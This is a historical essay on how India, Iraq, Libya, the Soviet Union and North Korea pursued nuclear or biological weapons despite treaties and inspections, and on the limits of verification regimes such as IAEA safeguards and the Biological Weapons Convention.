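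In August India refused to join a consensus on the text, so the Conference could not adopt it. The treaty's supporters then bypassed the Conference when Australia submitted the identical text to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Anyone designing a consensus rule has to decide whether to allow such a move. On 10 September 1996 the Assembly adopted the text by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. Bhutan and Libya voted with India, and Cuba, Lebanon, Mauritius, Syria and Tanzania abstained. Ghose said India would not sign, "not now, nor later".

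Like the commission that adopted the American plan in 1946, the Assembly could not bind the state it outvoted. But India lost its ability to stop the other members from having a treaty.

### The tests that satellites saw coming and the tests they missed

India had prepared to test nine months before this vote, which is the strongest evidence against blaming the vote for the 1998 tests. In December 1995, American satellites detected activity at Pokhran, the desert site of the 1974 explosion. The American ambassador confronted Indian officials with the evidence, the *New York Times* reported the story, and President Clinton telephoned Prime Minister Narasimha Rao. India did not test then, and historians still disagree about whether American pressure stopped Rao or he had other reasons for holding back.

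India made a second attempt to test in May 1996, when Atal Bihari Vajpayee of the Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) formed a government that lasted thirteen days. George Perkovich, in *India's Nuclear Bomb* (1999), a history based largely on interviews, reports that Vajpayee approved tests but held off because he was not sure he would survive a confidence vote. He lost power, and his successor did not carry out the tests.

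Vajpayee returned to office in March 1998. On 11 May India announced three nuclear tests, and on 13 May two more. American intelligence had missed the preparations. The Indians had learned in 1995 what the satellites could see, partly because the Americans had used the images to make their case. Crews worked mostly at night and put equipment back in its usual place by morning. Scientists wore army uniforms, and very few ministers knew the plan. The CIA's own inquiry, led by the retired admiral David Jeremiah, also blamed American officials for assuming that the BJP would not act on its public statements about nuclear weapons.

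India had less to hide than South Africa. Other governments had known since 1974 that it could make a nuclear explosion, and it was breaking no treaty. It had to hide only its preparations for the tests, and only for a few weeks, so that no one could talk it out of them.

### What moved India to test in 1998

The timing of the tests fits a change of government much better than it fits the Assembly's vote. The tests came twenty months after the vote, and two other coalition governments held office for most of that time. Both rejected the treaty, but neither tested, as one of them should have if losing the vote had been enough to provoke a test. The BJP, which had promised in its election platform to add nuclear weapons to the arsenal, tested within eight weeks of taking power.

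In a letter to Clinton, Vajpayee justified the tests by pointing to China, a nuclear-armed state that had attacked India in 1962, and to Pakistan, which he said China had helped to become a covert nuclear power. Pakistan had also tested a new medium-range missile, the Ghauri, on 6 April 1998, shortly before the Indian tests. These threats were real, but they don't explain the timing very well. Vajpayee had tried to test in 1996, before the Ghauri flew, and relations with China had been improving for several years. The letter was also meant to win over Clinton, who was more likely to sympathize with a fear of China than with a complaint about the test ban.

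Perkovich gives more weight to domestic causes, especially scientists who wanted to prove their designs and politicians who saw the bomb as a mark of national standing. Critics think he underrates the threats India faced. Sumit Ganguly, in *India's Pathway to Pokhran II* (1999), puts more emphasis on China and Pakistan and on India's failure to get a security guarantee from a great power. The two accounts disagree more about why India built the capability than about when it tested, since a long-standing threat can explain why a country wants a bomb without explaining why it tests in a particular month.

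The test ban is most useful for explaining why India hurried to test. The ban was under negotiation from 1994, so Rao's preparations in 1995 may have been an attempt to test before it was concluded. The Assembly's vote then set a timetable for pressure on holdouts, since the ratifying states could meet to discuss how to deal with them from September 1999, three years after the treaty opened for signature. A government that meant to test had good reason to do so before then.

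Vajpayee's next steps fit this reading. He immediately declared a halt to further tests, and in September 1998 he told the General Assembly that India did not want to delay the test-ban treaty's entry into force beyond September 1999, though India never signed it. India's objections about disarmament remained, but its scientists had their data. However, Vajpayee was also trying to get American sanctions lifted, and a softer line on the treaty was an obvious concession to offer.

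South Africa's exclusion came too late to explain its program and set no deadline for anything the government wanted to do. India's defeat also came long after its program had begun, but it threatened to make testing more damaging to India each year. The defeat may well have brought forward a test that a BJP government would have wanted anyway.

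## Iraq and Libya: secret nuclear programs by treaty members that no vote had blocked

Iraq and Libya joined the NPT, accepted IAEA safeguards and then hid nuclear weapons programs from the inspectors. Neither had lost a vote in the regime beforehand, so a lost vote cannot explain why they turned to secrecy. In 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed an Iraqi reactor that was under safeguards, and scholars still argue about whether the raid slowed Iraq's pursuit of a bomb or made it more serious. Libya pursued a bomb without any such attack to provoke it. Its program lasted about two decades and failed mostly because the country could not use what it bought.

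### Iraq's interest in a bomb before the raid

Iraq signed the NPT in 1969, a year after it acquired its first reactor from the Soviet Union. According to *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (Reiter, 2005), the Iraqi government began considering nuclear weapons as early as 1971 because it feared that Israel had them. Around the end of 1974, it asked France for a reactor well suited to making plutonium. France would not sell one, but in 1975 it agreed to supply a much less suitable research reactor, which became known as Osirak.

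The French refusal is the closest thing to an adverse decision in Iraq's early record, but it was a supplier's choice, made several years after Iraqi officials had started thinking about weapons.

Saddam Hussein, then vice president, said publicly in September 1975 that buying the French reactors was the first step toward "an Arab atomic weapon". According to Reiter, in December 1979, after he became president, he ordered his scientists to build a weapon in defiance of the NPT. In *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*, published by the Arms Control Association, former State Department official Bennett Ramberg cites historians who found in captured Iraqi archives that between 1978 and 1981 Saddam repeatedly told aides in private that Iraq needed nuclear weapons to confront Israel.

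### What the inspectors could see

Safeguards were supposed to cover all of Iraq's nuclear material, but the IAEA checked only what Iraq declared. Thome (1992), who served on the IAEA team that inspected Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, writes that before the war the agency knew only what it learned from twice-yearly visits to declared facilities at the Tuwaitha research center.

Inspectors did not see all of Tuwaitha. Someone who helped prepare the 1991 inspections recalled, in an account published by the American national laboratory PNNL, that Iraqi escorts had taken earlier visitors to only two or three facilities there. Earth banks 30 to 40 meters high surrounded the site to protect it from air attack, and inspectors did not know what was happening behind the banks.

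Iraq's declared nuclear material passed inspection because the secret work used other material and other buildings. When inspectors returned after the war, the reactor fuel they had been counting appeared to be intact. *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (Kelley 2023), an account by an engineer who took part in the weapons inspections in Iraq, Libya and South Africa, gives the example of a fertilizer plant at Al Qaim. The plant was also a major producer of refined uranium ore, which Iraq had never declared. The United States, unlike the IAEA, knew what the plant was making, and American aircraft bombed it on the third night of the 1991 air campaign.

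The agency had a right to demand "special inspections" beyond its routine ones. Kelley argues that it has hardly ever used this right, because such a demand challenges a sovereign state and can start a major crisis, and that it has forfeited the right as a result. In Iraq, the agency would also have needed some idea of where to look, and governments with that information were not sharing all of it.

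### The raid on Osirak

Before bombing the reactor, Israel pressed France to cancel the sale and leaked warnings to the press. In April 1979 explosions damaged the reactor cores in a French warehouse. Ramberg also attributes the killing of three scientists to Israel, although Reiter says only that Israeli agents may have been responsible. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak before it had begun operating.

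Osirak was probably a poor route to a bomb. An IAEA official estimated it might have made enough plutonium for one weapon every four years, while the US Congressional Research Service thought ten to thirty years more likely. Both estimates assumed that Iraq could evade inspection. French technicians worked at the site every day, and France controlled the fuel supply. Reiter concludes that the technicians or the IAEA would have noticed any serious diversion and that France would then have cut off the fuel.

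Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, and other critics argued that Iraq could invent reasons to keep inspectors out, as it had for a few months in 1980 after an Iranian air raid. Reiter replies that some French technicians stayed on site throughout and that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel. His reply is convincing for Osirak, but inspectors there could not have detected nuclear work at other sites.

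The Norwegian political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer interviewed Iraqi scientists after the American invasion of 2003. She found that before the raid the weapons effort was "both directionless and disorganized". Saddam had not given it a proper budget or an organization, and its scientists lacked large facilities outside safeguards. She believes Iraq meant Osirak to give them experience for a later reactor that nobody would inspect.

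The raid on Osirak made Saddam feel that he had to respond and got him to pay steady attention to nuclear weapons, according to the summary of Braut-Hegghammer's argument in The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*. Scientists who wanted a proper program could now persuade him to set one up. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) concludes that the attack "triggered a covert nuclear weapons program that did not previously exist", but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route.

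Iraq's nuclear program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion, according to Reiter, quoted in Hot Air's *The Osirak attack backfired and so will an attack on Iran* (2012). Other estimates roughly match the later figures. David Kay, who led some of the postwar inspections, told the US Senate in October 1991 that about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers had been involved, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*. *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* also reports that early estimates of the program's value, about $5 billion, later doubled. These figures only compare the program's small beginning with its size a decade later, so they cannot show how much of the growth the raid caused, and Iraq spent most of that decade at war with Iran.

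Others think the raid did more good than Braut-Hegghammer allows. Kenneth Pollack, a former US National Security Council staff member, argued that it delayed Saddam just long enough to keep him from having a bomb in either the Iran-Iraq War or the Gulf War. American intelligence was divided at the time. In *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983), CIA analysts judged that the raid was a significant setback but had probably not changed Iraq's long-range ambitions. According to The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021), the State Department's intelligence branch thought the raid might have done more harm than good and predicted that Iraq would spend years evading inspectors.

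Whether Iraq had a weapons program before the Israeli raid depends on what counts as a program. If an order from the top is enough, Iraq had one in December 1979, when Saddam gave his order, eighteen months before the attack. If a program also needs money, managers and somewhere to work, Braut-Hegghammer is probably right that Iraq had none before the raid. The raid therefore seems to explain fairly well why Saddam began to pursue a bomb in an organized way, out of the inspectors' sight, but it is a poor explanation for why he wanted one.

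The raid alone may not explain Iraq's shift to secret enrichment. The Duelfer Report, the official American investigation of Iraq's weapons, blamed the shift on both the loss of the reactor and Iraq's failure to replace it, in a passage quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005). France did not rebuild Osirak, although Saudi Arabia had agreed to help pay. If France had, more of Iraq's nuclear work might have stayed where inspectors could watch it.

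Governments almost everywhere condemned Israel's attack on Iraq, and in 1982 the regime's members voted against Israel's credentials. Iraq was winning votes while it was building up a program that violated the treaty.

In a Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect of such an attack may depend on how developed the country's nuclear industry is. A country with very little may find rebuilding too expensive, while one that has mastered the whole process may speed up its program. She offers this as a hypothesis, and there have been too few attacks to establish it. The strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026 have made the question urgent again.

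### How close Iraq came

Iraq's larger program ran badly for years. According to *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2016), in 1985 its leading scientists promised Saddam a breakthrough by 1990 without saying what it would be. By 1987 they knew they would miss the deadline, but nobody wanted to tell him. When they could no longer hide the delays, they made the mistake of blaming another agency, run by Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamil. Saddam put Kamil in charge of the weapons program. Kamil ignored a rule against seeking foreign help, bought equipment from Germany and elsewhere, and began to get results.

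Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. It also launched a crash program to build a weapon, and Ramberg reports that Iraq tried and failed to use the reactor fuel that was under IAEA safeguards for this. The IAEA learned of the crash program only in August 1995, just after Kamil defected to Jordan, when Iraqi officials disclosed information that they said he had ordered them to withhold.

Kamil told Saddam in the fall of 1990 that Iraq was on the threshold of a bomb. Braut-Hegghammer says this was untrue, but she thinks Iraq would most likely have acquired nuclear weapons in the mid-1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait, and Ramberg gives a similar date. Both estimates assume that the progress of the late 1980s would have continued. The program had often missed its targets, so a later date seems at least as plausible. Either way, a treaty member under regular inspection had come within several years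 of a weapon.

Inspectors uncovered the program because Iraq lost the war. The ceasefire terms let them go anywhere in the country, interview anyone and use whatever equipment they chose. During the second inspection, in June and July 1991, Iraqi officials refused them entry to sites at Abu Ghraib and Falluja and removed material against the chief inspector's orders. The inspectors had photographs, and the IAEA team concluded that Iraq had been running an undeclared program to enrich uranium.

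Wartime bombing had missed significant parts of the program because the planners did not know about them. Inspectors oversaw the destruction of buildings and equipment at Tuwaitha and at several sites that Iraq had never declared. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) notes in its history of the program that Iraq went on understating what it had achieved. In Kelley's view, inspectors had thoroughly documented that no nuclear program remained by the time the United States and its allies invaded in 2003.

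### What Libya tried to buy

Libya instead tried to buy almost everything. By several accounts, its government asked China for a finished bomb around 1970, and China refused. Libya then looked for the technology. It set up an atomic energy agency in 1973, officially for peaceful purposes, and brought a safeguards agreement into force in July 1980. According to the IAEA's final account of the program, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), Libya began importing nuclear material and conducting nuclear activities without reporting them in the early 1980s. Libya later confirmed that it had been trying to develop nuclear weapons from the mid-1980s until 2003.

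Libya's early purchases achieved little. The Soviet Union supplied a research reactor, but talks about two power reactors ended without an agreement. A Belgian firm sold Libya the design for a uranium-processing plant that Libya never built. A Japanese company supplied a smaller plant through an intermediary in 1986. Libya partly assembled it but never ran it. A foreign expert spent about ten years helping Libyan technicians develop centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, but they had not produced a working one by the time he left in 1992.

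Libya's other main source was A. Q. Khan, a leading figure in Pakistan's nuclear program, who sold enrichment technology abroad through a network of middlemen and manufacturers. When he first offered it to a Libyan official in January 1984, Libya declined because it lacked the people and industry to use it. The two sides reached an agreement around 1990, though the Libyans later felt they had overpaid for the information. After the UN Security Council imposed an embargo on Libya in 1992 over the bombing of airliners, much of the equipment Libya had ordered stayed in storage in Dubai.

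The embargo was a serious decision against Libya, but the Council did not impose it over nuclear work, and the program was already years old by then. Libya said the embargo was one of the things that held the program back.

Libya went back to Khan in 1995, and two years later it received 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for about 200 more. By October 2000 it had run a single machine successfully. It then ordered 5,000 centrifuges of a more advanced type and later raised the order to 10,000. Parts began arriving in large quantities in December 2002, but essential components were missing. Khan's network had also given Libya documents on designing and making a nuclear weapon.

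### The seized ship and the renunciation

In October 2003 American and British intelligence agencies tracked a German-owned freighter, the BBC China, carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. The owner diverted it to the Italian port of Taranto, where officials removed the cargo. On 19 December Libya announced that it was giving up its secret weapons programs.

Libyan envoys had opened secret talks with Britain and the United States about these weapons that March, seven months before the seizure, so the seizure may not have forced Libya to give them up. Kelley gives more weight to the invasion of Iraq, which began the same month as the talks, and Braut-Hegghammer's policy brief lists Libya among the states that have offered to trade their nuclear capabilities for better relations with Washington. The seizure may still have mattered, because Libya could no longer hope to bargain while hiding how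 much it had bought.

The IAEA Board of Governors censured Libya only after Libya had renounced its program. In its resolution of 10 March 2004, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004), the Board found that Libya had breached its safeguards agreement, but commended it for correcting the breach. The Board reported the matter to the Security Council "for information purposes only". The only decision against Libya over its nuclear work was therefore largely a formality.

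### Why the purchases did not add up to a weapon

Some of the equipment Libya had bought was broken, and no one in the country could repair it. Staff left other items unopened because they worried that the unsteady electricity supply would damage them. Braut-Hegghammer adds that sand clogged the pipes of the Soviet reactor and that scientists often failed to turn up for work, but the government had so few that it could not easily dismiss them. She traces much of this to Muammar Gaddafi, the country's ruler, who had dismantled most state institutions in the 1970s.

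The IAEA found that Libya could not design or make the components of a nuclear weapon, and saw no sign that anyone had tried to use the weapon documents. These findings are fairly secure, but parts of the history are less certain. The agency called some Libyan statements "consistent" with its evidence and others only "not inconsistent", meaning it had too little information to confirm them. Libya's first account of the program, in December 2003, left out its early dealings with Khan, which inspectors heard about in 2007 from members of his network.

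A country can buy parts and drawings, but it also needs people who can install, repair and coordinate them. Iraq, like Libya, bought from abroad, and its purchases seem to have helped because it had thousands of scientists and engineers to use them. Foreign help might shorten a program that already works reasonably well, but it did not make Libya's program succeed.

Buying equipment abroad also creates witnesses. The IAEA traced the second batch of centrifuge equipment to entities in thirteen countries, including Malaysia and Switzerland, and any of the people involved could have talked or left records. Kelley says that Western intelligence agencies knew a lot about Libya's dealings with Khan, although the weapon documents surprised them. Still, detection was far from certain. *Israel's Attacks on Nuclear Facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran*, published by the BESA Center, an Israeli think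 tank sympathetic to such strikes, acknowledges that Israeli intelligence missed the Libyan program altogether.

### The Additional Protocol of 1997

The discoveries in Iraq persuaded IAEA members that checking declared material was not enough. In May 1997 the IAEA Board approved a model Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its existing safeguards agreement. The table compares it with ordinary safeguards and the terms Iraq had to accept in 1991.

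| | Ordinary NPT safeguards | With an Additional Protocol | Iraq after 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state reports | Nuclear material and the facilities that handle it | Also fuel-cycle research, uranium mining, and trade in specialized nuclear equipment | Everything about its past program |
| Where inspectors go | Declared facilities, in routine inspections | Also other relevant places, usually on a day's notice | Anywhere, at any time |
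| Why the state accepts | NPT members must | It chooses to | It lost a war |

The wider reporting gives inspectors more to compare. If one state reports selling specialized equipment to another, the buyer should be able to show where it is. If inspectors find a discrepancy, they can ask to visit the site and take samples, since tiny traces of uranium can reveal undeclared work. A fertilizer plant that was secretly refining uranium ore would have been much harder to explain away under these rules.

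A determined state can still lie. Khan's network relied on intermediaries, and Libya obtained some uranium compounds in containers with false labels. Governments cannot report sales they do not know about. Inspectors also need a reason to search, connected to the state's declarations or nuclear activities, and the state can limit what they see to protect commercial or military secrets. If it refuses them entry, they have to take the dispute to the Board, as they did before 1997.

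The biggest gap in the Protocol is that no state has to sign it, and a state with a secret program has good reason to stay out. States with nothing to hide have good reason to accept it, because that reassures their neighbors. By October 2017, 148 countries had signed, according to the Congressional Research Service (2017). A state can also stop applying the Protocol. Iran applied it provisionally from January 2016 and suspended it in February 2021, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

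If enough innocent states sign the model Protocol, refusing may look suspicious and help inspectors decide where to concentrate. But Libya's refusal was not enough to expose its program. The Protocol was available throughout the years Libya was receiving Khan's centrifuges, and Libya broke no rule by staying outside it. It agreed to apply the Protocol on 29 December 2003, ten days after giving up the program.

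## Soviet biological weapons under a ban the Soviet Union helped to write

The Soviet Union and the United States settled the final text of the Biological Weapons Convention, and both signed it in April 1972. The Soviet Union then violated the treaty until the country dissolved. It had lost no vote over the treaty and could veto any investigation of itself, so being outvoted or overruled cannot explain its secret program. Soviet leaders approved a large expansion of the program a few months before signing, when the draft treaty already lacked provisions for inspections.

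### What the Convention bans, and who checks

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons program in November 1969. Britain, which had also given up its program, proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons, which earlier negotiations had always combined with chemical weapons. The Soviet Union opposed the idea at first but changed its position in 1971, and the two superpowers then worked out the final wording. They removed the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site verification, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), a summary of the long history he and Raymond Zilinskas published in 2012. No state voted against the text in the UN General Assembly in December 1971, and only France abstained, according to *The international settlement of disputes in the Biological Weapons Convention*. The treaty took effect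 on 26 March 1975.

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention forbids members to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. It also bans weapons and equipment designed to use them for hostile purposes. Article II requires members to destroy any of these items they already have or convert them to peaceful use.

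Whether work violates the ban thus depends largely on its purpose. A laboratory may lawfully grow a dangerous microbe to develop a vaccine, and much of its equipment would also suit a weapons program. Nuclear inspectors can measure the uranium or plutonium a state has declared and check whether any is missing. Measuring stocks helps much less with organisms that multiply, so an inspector would have to judge the purpose of the work from staff, records and buildings. The Convention did not create an agency like the IAEA to carry out such inspections.

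A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI. UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention* explains that members must cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. But the Soviet Union could veto an investigation. It could have left the treaty openly on three months' notice, but it chose to stay, which kept up the appearance that it was complying.

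### The expansion behind Biopreparat

The Soviet Union had been working on biological weapons since 1928. Leitenberg dates the Central Committee's approval of a "massive expansion" to the very end of 1971. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, places it between 1969 and 1971, which is also before the Soviet Union signed the ban.

A top-secret 1971 edict ordered the creation of Biopreparat, which was meant to look like a civilian organization. It ran the program's large civilian arm and reported to a directorate of the Ministry of Defense. The cover was believable because the country already had a big industry producing medicines and dietary supplements by similar methods. CISSM, a research center at the University of Maryland, says in its description of the 2012 history that Biopreparat's secret task was to apply genetic engineering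 to weapons.

The Soviet program became by far the largest biological weapons program any country has run, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012). Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research and production facilities across Biopreparat and the ministries of defense, agriculture and health, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven of the plants were ready to begin mass production if the leadership expected a major war. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* gives a similar total, with five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and plants under civilian cover. The budget is much harder to establish because the military's records are still secret.

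Zilinskas writes that because the biological program was about to become illegal, it was classified more highly than even the Soviet nuclear program. Very few officials knew about it, and those who later talked to historians mostly came from Biopreparat, where even managers were not cleared to learn how the leadership made its decisions.

The same caution applies to Ken Alibek's memoir *Biohazard* (1999), the best-known insider account. Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who defected in 1992, knew a great deal about how the organization worked, but parts of his story remain unconfirmed. For example, he wrote of plans to put biological warheads on intercontinental missiles, while Leitenberg reports no evidence that the Soviet Union possessed such a warhead.

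### Why Soviet leaders wanted it

One explanation is that Soviet leaders thought the Americans were cheating. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former American weapons buildings that were being converted into cancer laboratories, and complained that the visit was superficial. Scientists in the Soviet program had to attend briefings where the KGB, the security service, told them that the United States was still developing biological weapons. Some thought this was crude propaganda. Zilinskas believes that the heads of Soviet intelligence knew the American program had ended, but many lower-ranking officers and officials did not.

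The United States had encouraged this suspicion. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, they had a double agent claim that a secret offensive program continued. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of the deception only in early 1971, and it stopped by the middle of that year.

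According to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote that the deception may have led the Soviets to expand their anthrax program greatly. In 2014 Leitenberg concluded from his interviews that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. Both could be right, since a false report might have led Soviet leaders to enlarge one part of a program they wanted anyway. The Central Committee papers that Leitenberg obtained never mention the deception, but they do little to settle the question because they date from 1986 to 1992, long after the decision.

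Fear of American cheating cannot explain why the Soviet program began, because, according to Leitenberg, no other country had a biological weapons program in 1928. That fear may have helped the program's supporters argue for more money.

Some of those supporters were scientists. Soviet biology had fallen far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, who rejected modern genetics. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who advised the Politburo, wanted the state to pay for biology to catch up. Zilinskas reports that in 1970 or early 1971 Ovchinnikov sent the Central Committee a memorandum urging it to apply the new biotechnology to weapons. In a possibly apocryphal remark, he said that nobody there would fund ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". The main witness to the memorandum, Vladimir Pasechnik, who later defected, knew its contents only from friends.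 Still, nearly all the former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed named Ovchinnikov as the program's most influential advocate. Several added that he had no personal interest in weapons.

Ovchinnikov needed an ally in the armed forces and found one in General Yefim Smirnov, who had headed the biological program since the 1950s. Smirnov was under pressure from colleagues who thought the program had achieved little and was unnecessary now that the nuclear arsenal was growing. He could answer them by pointing to a new technology that the Americans might be turning into weapons. The General Staff was used to copying American advances, and Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, left most decisions about weapons to the military. The generals were also planning for a possible war with China, after Soviet and Chinese troops had clashed on the border in 1969.

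Lobbying seems to best explain the timing of the expansion, because Ovchinnikov gained his influence just as genetic engineering was becoming possible. Military habit better explains why a forty-year-old program still existed to be expanded. These judgments are tentative, because scientists may overrate a fellow scientist's influence and historians have not seen the General Staff's side of the argument.

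Another consideration, according to Zilinskas, was that the program would probably stay secret. Inspections would have made that less likely, although Moscow might then have refused to sign. The Americans agreed to remove inspections from the British draft and did give up their weapons, so the removal does not prove that the Soviets already planned to cheat. But Soviet influence over the text helped produce a treaty that the Soviet Union could break with little risk. Giving a powerful state a say in the rules may make it more willing to join, but in this case it did nothing to make the state comply.

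### The anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million about 1,400 kilometers east of Moscow, died of anthrax. Reports reached the Western press early the next year, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted communications from the spring of 1979. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, says they found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site called Compound 19, and signs that the defense minister had visited the city.

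The meat story lasted for years. In 1988 two Soviet doctors presented it in the United States, reporting 96 cases and 64 deaths. The American biologist Matthew Meselson and several colleagues heard them and thought the explanation plausible but wanted more evidence. They could not investigate in the city until June 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, had to reconstruct the epidemic from other sources. They started with a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had used to compensate families. They checked it against gravestones and pathologists' notes from 42 autopsies, and interviewed relatives and friends of 43 of the people listed. They removed three names because preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax, and added one unidentified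 man, which gave 66 deaths. Their count of 11 survivors is less certain, since the Soviet doctors' figures imply 32.

The team then mapped where patients had probably spent their days in the first week of April. It had enough information to place 66 people, some of them survivors. Of these, 57 had been in a narrow strip about four kilometers long that ran from Compound 19 to the city's southern edge, and three more lived there. Five of the 57 lived and worked elsewhere, but the team placed them in the strip because they had attended military reserve classes at an army base next to Compound 19, starting on Monday 2 April. Airport weather records showed that between that day and the first recorded illness, on 4 April, the wind had blown along the strip only on the Monday. Sheep and cattle had died of anthrax in six villages farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometers away.

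Contaminated meat was unlikely to have caused cases along the path of the wind, and Meselson and colleagues concluded that anthrax had escaped into the air from the military facility. Their evidence for the source is very strong, but it is weaker evidence of what the facility was doing. Officials there claimed to have been working on a vaccine, which the Convention allows. Other governments had no right to inspect the facility, so even an accident that killed at least 66 people did not prove a violation.

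### Defectors, an admission and closed laboratories

Proof of the program came from people who had worked in it. Pasechnik, who directed one of its main research institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Leitenberg dates his defection to late October and Zilinskas to March; the later date fits better with the formal protest that Britain and the United States made in March 1990. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Pasechnik revealed that the program was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated.

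Between May 1990 and July 1991, Western leaders and diplomats pressed the Soviet government as many as fifteen times to close the program. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it. The Politburo had begun discussing the program in November 1986 and had considered destroying the stockpiles while keeping everything else. Leitenberg points out that military officials habitually lied to Gorbachev and that he was losing his hold on power. A secret program of this size had defenders, and by then even Gorbachev may not have been able to shut it down easily.

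Boris Yeltsin, who became leader of an independent Russia in January 1992, admitted under American pressure that the Soviet Union had run an offensive program and that it had continued until March 1992. He promised to abolish it and dismiss the officers in charge, but they kept their posts. After more defections, Russia, Britain and the United States signed a joint statement in September 1992 in which Russia promised access to its military biological facilities. Russian negotiators then obstructed the talks on how visits would work, and the talks ended in 1996 with the military laboratories still closed to inspectors.

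American and European aid achieved more at the civilian sites. It funded the conversion of former Biopreparat and agriculture ministry facilities and brought in foreigners, who were able to confirm that the work had become peaceful. Biopreparat had good reason to accept the aid because it had lost more than half its scientists after 1991. The three main military laboratories did not admit foreigners on any terms.

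Since Vladimir Putin came to power, Russia's official position has been that the Soviet program was purely defensive. The US State Department (2025) says that Russia "maintains an offensive biological warfare program" and violates Articles I and II. It says Russia absorbed the Soviet program without dismantling it, and cites continuing renovation at a military institute in Sergiyev Posad that once worked on weapons. The published evidence is mostly about secrecy, incomplete declarations and construction, which would also be consistent with defensive work that Russia does not want to show. The US government may have better evidence that it has not released. Leitenberg wrote in 2014 that outsiders could not know whether the military laboratories still ran an offensive program.

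### Attempts to add inspections

Members of the Convention spent much of the 1990s negotiating a protocol to check compliance. A draft from the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1999) included declarations, procedures for clarifying doubts and a permanent organization. In July 2001 the United States rejected the protocol, arguing that it would not catch cheats and could expose American defensive research and companies' secrets, and the negotiations collapsed. The first objection had some force, since Iraq had declared some sites and hidden others, but without the protocol the Convention still had no inspections at all.

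Members still exchange annual declarations, which nobody verifies. In its declarations, Russia has consistently reported "nothing new to declare" about its defensive research, according to the US State Department.

The treaty's complaint procedure has not made up for its lack of verification. Wikipedia's *Biological Weapons Convention* records a single use of Article VI, in 2022, when Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories and asked the Security Council to set up a commission of inquiry. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, the Council rejected the proposal that November, and the UN had said in March that it had no information about any violation. The Russian International Affairs Council's *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind* argues that without verification the treaty is becoming an arena for political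 accusations. Russia has contributed heavily to this, but inspectors with a right of entry could have tested its accusations as well as those against it.

In 2022 the members set up a working group to strengthen the Convention, and compliance and verification are among the group's seven topics. CBW Events (2026) lists the group's ninth session for 17 to 21 August 2026 in Geneva.

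## North Korea: refused inspections, censure and withdrawal

North Korea is the only member to have announced its withdrawal from the NPT, and it has done so twice. The first announcement came in March 1993, 15 days after the IAEA Board demanded access to two sites that inspectors suspected of holding nuclear waste. The second came in January 2003, four days after the Board told North Korea to let inspectors back in. The timing suggests that the Board's decisions helped prompt both announcements. But North Korea had almost certainly hidden plutonium from inspectors before either decision, so the decisions cannot explain its secret work.

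### A declaration that did not add up

Soviet engineers helped North Korea build a nuclear research center at Yongbyon from the late 1950s. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, North Korea began building a reactor there on its own in 1979. The reactor was small, but it ran on natural uranium, which the country could mine at home, and it produced plutonium in its fuel. It started up in 1986. About a year later North Korea began building the Radiochemical Laboratory, a plant for separating plutonium from used fuel, a process called reprocessing.

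Outside experts disagree about when this became a weapons program. The International Peace Institute's *North Korea and the NPT*, written before the treaty's 2010 review conference, reports that some date it to the 1970s and others to much later. The government may have kept its options open for years without making a single clear decision.

North Korea joined the NPT on 12 December 1985. It signed "begrudgingly", according to *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT* (Du Preez and Potter, 2003), because the Soviet Union had made membership a condition of nuclear assistance. Its safeguards agreement was due within eighteen months but took more than six years, coming into force on 10 April 1992. By then the new reactor had been running for about six years without inspection.

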